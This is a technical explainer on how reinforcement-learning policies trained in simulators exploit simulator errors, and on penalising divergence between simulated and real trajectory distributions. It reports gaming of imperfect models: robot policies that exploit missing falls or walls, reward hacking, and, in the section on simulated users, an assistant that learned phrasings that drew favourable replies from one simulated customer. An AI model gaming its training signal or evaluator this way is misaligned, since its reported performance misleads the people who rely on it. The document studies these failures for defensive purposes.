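# Keeping simulator-trained policies to trajectories the real system can produce

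## Simulators, policies and the distributions they produce

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. Engineers often train a policy in a simulator, a computer model of the robot, vehicle or plant they want to control, and then move it to the real system. The policy can fail there if its high simulated score depended on behaviour that the simulator permits but the real system does not. One family of remedies leaves the simulator unchanged and subtracts a penalty from the training objective that grows as the policy's simulated runs depart from what the real system would do.

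### Why engineers train in simulators, and why simulators are wrong

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and some errors are too harmful to allow in the real world. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) gives driving, flying aeroplanes and devising medical treatments as examples. Simulators can also run orders of magnitude faster than real time, with many copies running at once, so an agent can gather decades of experience in days (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, 2019).

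Simulation can produce robot data much faster than people can record it on real robots. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that the developers of GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, generated 780,000 simulated runs in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. It also reports that 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to record 76,000 runs of human-controlled real robots for DROID. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat the effort of collecting simulated samples as negligible and try to minimise only the number of real ones.

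A simulator is less accurate than the real system because it consists of approximations. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues where these fail. Most robot simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies, while real links bend and vibrate. They reduce the contact between two surfaces to a few points with a simplified law of friction. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque. Simulated parts do not wear as real ones do. Even when the equation of motion is correct, solving it in discrete time steps introduces small errors.

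Some of these faults are incorrect parameter values, which better measurement can fix, but others are missing mechanisms. *Physical AI* gives the example of a hypothetical fleet of robots that open office drawers. At one site the pulls keep stalling, even though the same pull succeeds in the simulated office. A force-sensing gripper reveals that the real drawer has a soft-close damper, which the simulated drawer lacks and which no friction coefficient could reproduce.

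### The decision process

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a current account of it. Its parts are these:

- The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one step, such as a car's position or a patient's condition.
- The *action* $a$ is what the agent does there: a turn of the wheel, a choice of drug.
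- The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ are the probabilities of each next state $s'$, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters.
- The *reward* $r(s, a, s')$ is the score for that one transition.
- The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

The agent's aim is a large *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

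$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Since policies and dynamics both involve chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, $J(\pi)$.

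A simulator and the real system are two such processes. From here on, we assume that they have the same states, actions, reward, discount factor and starting conditions, and differ only in their dynamics, $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$. A single policy $\pi$ therefore has two expected returns, $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$. Eysenbach and colleagues and Wagenmaker and colleagues make the same assumption. *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues, 2023) also makes it, on the ground that practitioners usually know the task they have set but can only estimate the physics.

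The assumption leaves out three other gaps that *Physical AI* lists alongside the one in dynamics. Real sensors make errors, as when a depth camera fails to detect a shiny surface. The robot may meet objects and starting positions that training never covered. A policy that succeeds in simulation may also fail in reality, because a simulated check might count a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth in its socket, even if it would not have held. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge the perception gap in a footnote, but respond that mismatched dynamics are common in practice, especially where contact is involved.

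The boundary between action and dynamics differences is also somewhat loose. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) classifies motor delay under actions, whereas *Physical AI* classifies it under dynamics. Either classification works. If the state includes commands that have not yet reached the motor, the delay is another difference between $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$.

### A shortcut and a detour

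Suppose a robot has to cross a building and makes one choice, between a shortcut and a detour. It earns a reward of 10 for arriving by the shortcut and 7 for arriving by the detour, which takes longer. In the real building a barrier blocks the shortcut, but the simulator leaves the barrier out. A real robot that tries the shortcut stops at the barrier and earns nothing.

The reward function is the same in both systems. It gives 10 for the transition (start, shortcut, goal), 7 for (start, detour, goal) and 0 for (start, shortcut, barrier). Only the dynamics differ. After "shortcut", $P_{\text{sim}}$ puts all its probability on the goal and $P_{\text{real}}$ puts all of it on the barrier. Because reward depends on the next state, this difference affects the policy's score. If the robot received 10 merely for choosing the shortcut, the policy would score the same in both systems.

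With one choice to make, a policy is one number, the probability $p$ of taking the shortcut. Its expected returns are

$$J_{\text{sim}} = 10p + 7(1-p) = 7 + 3p, \qquad J_{\text{real}} = 7(1-p).$$

Training on simulated reward alone pushes $p$ up to 1, where the real return is zero.

Eysenbach and colleagues use a similar example, in which the real system has a wall that the simulator lacks. Kadian and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. A robot that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Trained agents used the sliding to cut corners through space that no robot could enter in reality. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) still gives shortcuts through non-navigable space as its example of a simulator artefact that policies overfit to.

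### One policy, two sets of trajectories

A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one run: $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2$ and so on. Its probability is the probability of the starting state, $\rho_0(s_0)$, multiplied at each step by one factor from the policy and one from the dynamics.

$$p(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Putting $P_{\text{sim}}$ into this formula gives the policy's trajectory distribution in the simulator, and putting $P_{\text{real}}$ into it gives the one in the real system. Dividing the first by the second is instructive, because the starting term and every policy term cancel:

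$$\frac{p_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{real}}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{P_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

For any given trajectory, the difference between the simulator and the real system comes only from their dynamics. But the policy determines which trajectories occur, and so how much of that difference appears. A robot that always takes the detour has the same trajectory distribution in both systems, even though the simulator is still wrong about the shortcut. Changing the policy can therefore reduce the difference between the distributions without correcting the simulator.

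Small errors compound because the factors multiply. Suppose a robot walks 100 steps, and each step always succeeds in the simulator but succeeds 99% of the time in reality. The real robot finishes the walk with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. Daoudi and colleagues cite this accumulation as a reason policies usually fail when engineers transfer them directly.

A trajectory is *feasible* if the real system would produce it with non-negligible probability under some policy. The run (start, shortcut, goal) is not feasible because its probability on the real system is zero under every policy.

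### Visitation distributions

Distributions over whole trajectories are unwieldy, since the number of possible trajectories explodes with their length. Most of the theory works instead with how often a policy visits each part of the system. The state visitation distribution is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s),$$

in which later visits count for less and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the total equal 1. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version that includes actions as the policy's "footprint", a record of where it spends its time and what it does there.

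There are three levels of detail, each built from the one before:

- states, $d^{\pi}(s)$;
- state-action pairs, $\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$;
- transitions, $\nu^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$.

Each exists in a simulated and a real version, such as $\nu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}$ and $\nu^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$. All three discard the order of events. For the return this costs nothing, because expected return is just the average reward over visited transitions, scaled by the effective horizon:

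$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \nu^{\pi}}\left[r(s,a,s')\right]$$

So if a policy has the same transition visitation in the simulator and in reality, it earns the same expected return in both.

The choice of level affects whether a comparison detects the barrier. At the robot's one decision, the pair (start, shortcut) has probability $p$ in both systems, so comparing state-action pairs shows no difference. But $\nu_{\text{sim}}$ gives probability $p$ to arriving at the goal by the shortcut, while $\nu_{\text{real}}$ gives it zero. In a longer task, the barrier would change the robot's later states as well, so the coarser distributions would also differ, one step later.

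### Measuring the difference between two distributions

A divergence turns the difference between two probability distributions into a number, which is zero when they are equal. Four of them recur in this field. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over outcomes $x$:

- *Total variation* is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event. For discrete outcomes it equals $\tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$.
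- *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average under $P$ of the log ratio of the two probabilities, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$.
- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their even mixture $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ and averages the results: $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$.
- *Wasserstein distance* is the least work that turns $P$ into $Q$, counting work as probability moved times distance moved. Zhu and colleagues suggest picturing one pile of sand reshaped into another.

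In this example, a robot pushes a box towards a mark two metres away, and the box either reaches the mark or stays where it is. The table compares three pairs of beliefs about the push, using natural logarithms.

| Simulator (reaches, stays) | Real system (reaches, stays) | Total variation | KL(sim ‖ real) | KL(real ‖ sim) | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.8 m |
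| 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0.9 | infinite | 2.30 | 0.53 | 1.8 m |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.69 | 2 m |

In the first row, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{sim} \,\|\, \text{real})$ is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37$, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. KL is asymmetric, so its users have to choose a direction. In the second row, the real box never reaches the mark, so $\mathrm{KL}(\text{sim} \,\|\, \text{real})$ divides by zero and is infinite. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{real} \,\|\, \text{sim})$ stays finite because the simulator gives positive probability to the one outcome that really happens. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. In general, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite whenever $P$ gives positive probability to something outside the support of $Q$. A simulator that lacks a real barrier produces such outcomes.

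The third row shows a different weakness. Once the two distributions have no outcome in common, total variation stays at its maximum of 1 and Jensen-Shannon at its maximum of $\log 2$, however far apart the outcomes are. If the mark were two centimetres away, only the Wasserstein column would change. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) makes the same point with two parallel lines. As one line slides towards the other, the Wasserstein distance falls smoothly to zero, while the other three measures stay constant until the lines coincide. A constant measure gives no guidance to a learner that follows small improvements. The drawback of Wasserstein is that someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two outcomes. Metres work for a box, but the choice is much less obvious for a state that mixes joint angles, speeds and contact forces. Zhu and colleagues stress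 that the method's effectiveness depends heavily on this choice.

Jensen-Shannon is symmetric, but *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that it has no closed formula for many common distributions. Some inequalities let results about one measure carry over to another. Chen and colleagues give the most useful one, that KL is at least twice the square of total variation, so a small KL forces a small total variation. In the first row, KL is 0.37 and the lower bound is $2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.32$. *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022) states that, with base-2 logarithms, Jensen-Shannon never exceeds total variation.

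### Regularisation

Regularisation means adding a penalty to an objective so that the optimiser gives up some of what it was maximising in exchange for another property. In reinforcement learning the usual form is

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) - \alpha D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the policy, or the behaviour it produces, lies from some reference, and the penalty weight $\alpha \ge 0$ sets the rate of exchange. At $\alpha = 0$ the penalty vanishes. As $\alpha$ grows, closeness to the reference counts for more and reward for less.

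Such penalties were widely used before anyone applied them to faulty simulators. Daoudi and colleagues trace their method to "conservative" algorithms, which improve a policy in steps and keep each new version close to the last, because the estimates behind each step are reliable only near the current policy. Suppose one candidate update promises a gain of 3 in return at a divergence of 0.5 from the current policy, and another promises a gain of 2 at a divergence of 0.1. Without a penalty, the first scores higher. With $\alpha = 5$, they score 0.5 and 1.5, so the second scores higher. The ranking changes at $\alpha = 2.5$, and the formula doesn't determine whether $\alpha$ should be above or below that value.

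The reference determines what the penalty protects against. Conservative algorithms use the previous policy as the reference, and methods that learn from a fixed dataset often use the policy that generated the data. To keep a policy from relying on a simulator's mistakes, Daoudi and colleagues compare transition visitation in the simulator with transition visitation in the real system, which penalizes the shortcut but not the detour. However, $\nu_{\text{real}}$ contains $P_{\text{real}}$, which nobody can write down. It has to be estimated from transitions recorded in the real system, the scarce and expensive data that the simulator was supposed to replace.

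## What it means for a policy to exploit a simulator

In the building example, the shortcut scores higher than the detour in the simulator and lower in the real system. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds an exact definition on this reversal. A simulator and a real system are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

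This definition doesn't depend on the size of the simulator's error. A simulator that overstated every policy's return by 5 would still rank the policies correctly, and training in it would still find the best one. A simulator with much smaller errors can produce a reversal if those errors favour the worse policy.

A reversal involves two systems and a set of policies, but to call one trained policy an exploiter, we also need to know where its advantage comes from. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy reaches transitions that the simulator misestimates and earns a high return there that does not carry over to the real system. A policy therefore exploits a simulator when training favors it over an available policy that does better in the real system, and when that preference depends on simulated reward from transitions whose probabilities are wrong. An engineer can check this dependence by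 correcting those transitions and retraining. With the barrier added to the simulated building, $J_{\text{sim}}$ becomes $7(1-p)$, and training reduces the probability of the shortcut to 0.

### Three failures that look similar

Small errors can accumulate over a run even if no optimiser has selected for them. The robot in the earlier 100-step walk would usually fail to finish, whether it learned its gait in the simulator or an engineer wrote the gait by hand. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured this drift in neural networks that simulate ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh fed the networks recorded joint commands, so no policy was searching for errors to exploit. The robot travelled 1.5 metres in two seconds, and over that time one type of network misplaced it by 0.51 metres and another by 0.84.

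One way to separate drift from exploitation is to compare the simulated and real returns of a policy that was not optimised in the simulator. Drift affects this policy too, and may raise or lower its simulated return. If the trained policy's simulated return is inflated by much more, the likely reason is that training selected for behaviour that benefits from the simulator's errors.

The two problems are related, because accumulated error leaves more room for reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a tight bound for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation between simulated and real next-state probabilities, and $H$ the effective horizon. Rearranging the bound, the largest reversal that remains possible is

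$$\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{H - 1 + 1/\delta},$$

where a reversal of size $\varepsilon$ means that each system prefers its own favourite by at least that much. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 10, $\varepsilon$ is 0.83, out of a maximum return of 10. With a horizon of 100 it is about 50, out of a maximum of 100. The same 1% error is a nuisance in the first case and can ruin the ranking in the second.

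*Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a method that plans actions inside a learned model, and tests whether it exploits that model by comparing predicted with actual returns on a task called Acrobot Swingup. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the method predicting only a short way ahead and planning again at every step.

A badly specified reward is a different fault from inaccurate simulator dynamics. Suppose the building robot earns its 10 for coming within a metre of the goal, and it parks on the wrong side of a thin wall. The real robot would do the same and earn the same 10, so the simulator's prediction was correct, but the reward didn't match what the designer wanted. Scoring the policy in the real system with the reward function used in training shows which fault is present. The dynamics are at fault if the score falls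 sharply, and the reward is at fault if the score stays about the same but the designer is still unhappy.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" to mean that an agent gets high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation process, without accomplishing the intended task. Formally, this is the same kind of reversal as exploitation, but with two reward functions in one system instead of two sets of dynamics under one reward function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not vice versa. For example, if the reward function gives reward for pressing the left button at every step and the designer wanted the right one, no change to the dynamics could produce that disagreement, because what happens after each press affects neither score.

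Under mild conditions, any finite list of policies has an imperfect but informative reward function that never reverses the ranking of any two of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes this result from Skalse and colleagues (2022), with a slight correction, and gives a counterexample to the corresponding guarantee for simulators. Choosing from a short list of policies therefore does not, by itself, rule out exploitation.

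Exploiting a simulator can also be confused with ordinary failure in unfamiliar states. Suppose someone leaves a chair in the detour corridor, and the robot, which trained only in empty corridors, drives into it. This is an ordinary failure, because training never rewarded the robot for anything to do with chairs. To check whether the simulator models chairs correctly, one can add a chair to it and run the same policy. If the simulated robot also crashes, the simulator is right about chairs and training left them out. If the simulated robot passes through the chair, the simulator is wrong, and a policy could exploit the error once training includes chairs.

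This boundary is less clear when the simulator is itself a neural network trained on recordings. Its predictions are unreliable in states missing from the recordings, and training may reward a policy for reaching those states.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A training algorithm receives only the simulated score. It cannot distinguish reward for good behaviour from reward due to simulator error, so it increases both.

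Even when a simulator's errors are random and unbiased, the policy that scores highest tends to be overrated. Suppose ten policies each have a true return of 0, and the simulator scores each one with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten scores averages about 1.5, although the policy that earned it still has a true return of 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*: the average overestimate is 0.56 with two alternatives, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It grows slowly from there, to roughly 3.2 with a thousand.

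The proof takes two lines. Write $v_i$ for the true value of policy $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the policy with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one with the highest true value. Then $\hat v_{i^*} \ge \hat v_{i'}$ and $v_{i^*} \le v_{i'}$, so

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and $i'$ does not depend on them. The left-hand side, the disappointment with the chosen policy, therefore averages at least zero.

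The choice does no harm when all ten policies are equally worthless, but it can if there is an eleventh with a true return of 1 that the simulator scores correctly. The chance that at least one of the other ten scores above 1 is $1 - 0.841^{10}$, or about 82%. When that happens, training picks a policy with a true return of 0 over one with a true return of 1, which is a reversal in the sense defined above.

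The overestimate is largest when the policies have equal true values. When one policy is far better than the rest, noise seldom changes which policy is chosen. Errors that all the policies share also matter less, because they move every score together. A barrier missing from the simulator raises the scores of exactly those policies that would hit it, so the error it causes is neither random nor shared.

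Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a version of this overestimate for robots. They consider an engineer who doesn't know the robot's physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients, and who trains on $n$ simulators with randomly drawn values. Let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be a policy's average return over those $n$ simulators. The simulation optimisation bias is

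$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \hat J_n(\pi)\right] - \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right] \ge 0.$$

The first term is the best score that training finds, averaged over possible draws of the simulators. The second is the best average return that any single policy can achieve over all parameter values. By Jensen's inequality, the first is at least as large as the second, because the policy in the first term can differ for each draw.

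Muratore and colleagues illustrate the idea with a catapult that may stand on Mars or Venus, but the arithmetic is easier with a robot on one of two equally likely floors.

| Policy | Return on a slippery floor | Return on a rough floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Short steps | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow shuffle | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best policy overall is the slow shuffle, which averages 6. If the engineer draws one simulator, training always finds a policy that scores 10 on that floor, so the bias is 4. If she draws two, half the time she gets both floors and training finds the shuffle, which scores 6. The other half, she gets the same floor twice and training again finds a policy that scores 10. The training score then averages 8, so the bias falls to 2. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, the best training score never rises as the number of simulators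 grows.

Their definition treats the real system as another draw from the same distribution as the simulators. If the simulators are identical and all lack the barrier, the bias is zero, but the shortcut still fails in the real system. So the bias measures overfitting to the simulators the engineer happened to draw, not the performance lost because all of them omit a mechanism.

Most reinforcement learning chooses among policies that vary continuously, which makes reversals almost unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a reversed pair exists whenever the set includes every small adjustment to some policy, unless the simulator and the real system rank all policies in the set identically or one of the two gives every policy the same return. The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the simulated return and lowers the real one, the policies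 before and after it form a reversed pair. In the building, raising the probability of the shortcut by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the simulated return and subtracts 0.7 from the real one.

The result holds even among near-optimal policies, so discarding the obviously bad ones does not help. However, the proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and it counts reversals of any size. It shows that a reversed pair exists, not that training will find one that matters.

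A policy can exploit a simulator even when the simulator's average accuracy is high. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that developers usually train simulators to predict well on average over recorded data, while a policy's performance depends on the worst error the policy can reach. If one recorded transition in a thousand involves the barrier, a simulator that gets only those transitions wrong is still 99.9% accurate on the recording, yet a policy trained in it can take the shortcut every time. They propose training the simulator against policies that search for its errors, which changes the simulator rather than the penalty on the policy.

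### A simulator that had never seen a fall

Singh's audit, published in November 2026, details a case involving the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts ANYmal D's next state from its recent states and joint commands. A policy can train entirely on runs the network generates, called imagined episodes. The network's developers had released one trained version and a recording of ten 20-second walks. Singh rebuilt the network from the papers and code, trained copies of it on the recording, and trained policies inside three of those copies.

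In the rebuilt simulators, the policies fell in at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%). When Singh then ran the same policies in what he calls physics, they fell in all 80 episodes.

"Physics" here means Singh's hand-built model of the robot in MuJoCo, a physics engine. He ran nothing on hardware, and even the developers' recording came from a simulation, so the test compares one simulator with another, more trusted one. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model, so walking there is at least possible.

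Singh traces the failure to the recording. None of its 10,000 rows contains a fall, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from. When given the true states leading up to a fall in MuJoCo, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in 0 to 12% of cases. The recording also covered little of what the policies had to do, since only 12.8% of the speeds and turning rates requested in training were close to one in the recording.

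The policies then moved away from the recorded data, to imagined states and commands that lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. A policy that Singh trained in the developers' released network had a ratio of 1.9 and fell in 10% of episodes. Singh argues that reinforcement learning found the region where the simulator was wrong in the policy's favour, and that a simulator trained on a recording of flawless walking could not learn to model failure.

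The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence does not quite meet the strict definition. The three failed policies walked worse than the policy from the released network but had higher imagined returns, 3.79 to 5.13 against 2.07. However, each return came from a different simulator, and a strict test would score both kinds of policy in the same one.

Two other failures in the audit have different causes. Singh also rebuilt the network with five prediction heads and subtracted their disagreement from the reward. One policy trained in this version fell in every MuJoCo episode, but it was not exploiting missing falls, because the simulator also predicted a fall by about step 17 of every imagined episode. In another simulator, which Singh trained on 6 million transitions from his MuJoCo model, the policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step because the penalty for disagreement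 outweighed any reward for walking. This is a fault in the training objective, a case of badly specified reward.

Other learned simulators are similarly optimistic. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates inside learned simulators of robot manipulation with those in a conventional simulator. Two of the learned simulators consistently overestimated success, especially for the weaker policies. The suggested reason is again that a simulator trained mainly on successful demonstrations stays optimistic when a policy departs from them. The comparison only evaluated existing policies, so it does not show that policies learn to exploit this optimism during training.

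### Simulated users

The simulator can also be a language model that plays a person. Developers who train an assistant to handle customer requests often use a second model to write the customer's messages. *LOGIGEN* (2026) documents what it calls user-simulator hacking in this setting. Its developers trained one agent with a simulated user at a temperature of 0.1, which made the user's replies nearly fixed, and another with a user at 1.0, which made them more random. The first agent earned higher rewards sooner but did worse when other models played the user.

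The agent that looked better in training did worse with the replacement users. The developers attribute this to response patterns it had learned that were specific to one simulated user, such as ways of phrasing a question that reliably drew a favourable answer. The replacement users were also language models, so the experiment does not measure how either agent would do with people.

Simulated users differ from people in ways that an agent could exploit. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 human participants on 165 tasks. GPT-5.1, one of the simulators, overrated the assistant's overall performance by 18% of the scale. But the study did not train an agent to exploit this flaw.

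### The transferability approach

More than a decade earlier, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2012), who evolved robot controllers, had argued that the most efficient solutions in simulation often depend on phenomena that the simulator models badly. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) write that optimisation algorithms have "no reason to avoid exploiting every badly modeled phenomena that increase performance".

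Their main experiment used a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers set its gait, and its score was the distance it covered in 10 seconds. They evolved gaits in simulation ten times and tested the best gait from each run on the real robot. These gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 in reality. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

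The gaits differed in only two numbers, so the researchers could map the whole range with 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. Gaits in one corner of the map scored highly in simulation and very badly in reality, but many others covered more than 900 millimetres in both. This is unusually direct evidence that the search's choice of gaits matters, because the simulator was accurate for many good gaits and the search often settled on others. Accumulated error probably contributed too. The researchers note that fast, unstable gaits are more sensitive to small inaccuracies, so a search for speed also tends to select gaits that the simulator predicts poorly.

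They kept the simulator and gave the search a second objective, *transferability*, which is higher when a gait behaves similarly in simulation and in reality. To score it, they need a measure of mismatch, which the 2012 paper calls the simulation-to-reality disparity. For the walking robot, they ran a gait in both systems, tracked the centre of the body, and added up the squared distances between the two paths:

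$$D(c) = \sum_t \left\lVert x^{\text{sim}}_t(c) - x^{\text{real}}_t(c) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is the gait and $x_t$ the position of the robot's centre at time $t$. A disparity of zero means that the simulator predicted the whole path correctly.

The method estimates $D$ from about ten real trials, because measuring it for every candidate would require a real trial of each and defeat the purpose of the simulator. It describes each gait by three features of its simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. It then predicts a new gait's disparity from those of the tested gaits, giving more weight to gaits with similar features. The search ran for 200 generations of 40 candidates, and every 20 generations the researchers tested the candidate that differed most from the rest on the real robot. They then chose the gait with the highest simulated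 score among those above a set level of transferability.

Ten trials would be far too few to learn an accurate simulator, but Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where an existing one fails is easier. Many simulators, for example, make robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A model of the disparity between simulation and reality can flag such runs with a simple threshold on height, without modeling the physics of impact correctly.

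The gaits that this method chose covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. They also went further on the real robot than gaits from any of the alternatives. These included evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 trials, and evolving them in simulation and then refining them with ten steps of local search on the robot. The best possible gait in each system covered about 1,500 millimetres, and the search found neither, so the method did give up some performance.

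## The penalty on divergence and the guarantee behind it

The transferability method kept reward and mismatch as two separate objectives. A penalty combines them into one, at a fixed rate of exchange:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \alpha\, D\left(\nu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}} \,\|\, \nu^{\pi}_{\text{real}}\right)$$

Both visitation distributions come from the same policy $\pi$, one in the simulator and the other in the real system. A policy therefore scores high only if it earns a high simulated return from transitions that are about as common in reality. Computing $D$ exactly would require running every candidate policy in the real system, so practical methods approximate the objective, but the theory is clearest for the exact version.

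With KL as the divergence, the penalty splits into two terms. The policy's action probabilities are the same in both systems and cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}} \,\|\, \nu^{\pi}_{\text{real}}) = \mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}} \,\|\, d^{\pi}_{\text{real}}) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right].$$

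The first term compares the states the policy reaches, and the second compares what happens next, averaged over the policy's simulated visits. An exploit gets its extra reward from transitions the simulator makes much too likely. Those transitions raise the second term, and if the penalty is weighted heavily enough, it exceeds the gain. If a policy meets only transitions the simulator gets right, both terms are zero, however wrong the simulator is elsewhere. Such policies are ranked by reward alone.

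Conservative algorithms, which penalise distance from an earlier policy, lack this property. They would penalise a robot's new gait even if the simulator modelled it perfectly.

### How divergence limits the loss on transfer

Daoudi and colleagues justify the penalty with a lower bound on real return. The proof starts from the identity given earlier, that expected return is the average reward over visited transitions multiplied by the effective horizon. Subtracting the simulated return from the real one gives

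$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a,s'} r(s,a,s') \left[\nu^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s,a,s') - \nu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s')\right].$$

Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute value that the reward can take. No term in the sum can then exceed $R_{\max}$ times the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Those absolute differences add up to twice the total variation, so

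$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \mathrm{TV}(\nu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}, \nu^{\pi}_{\text{real}}).$$

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the largest possible return is 100. With a total variation of 0.01, the policy's return falls by at most 2 on transfer. At 0.1, it could fall by up to 20. At 0.5, the limit is 100 and the bound is vacuous, since even a policy with a perfect return in simulation could get a return of 0 on the real system.

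The bound is looser than necessary when rewards are never negative. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward changes both returns by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same, but $R_{\max}$ falls from 1 to 0.5. The possible losses then halve to 1, 10 and 50.

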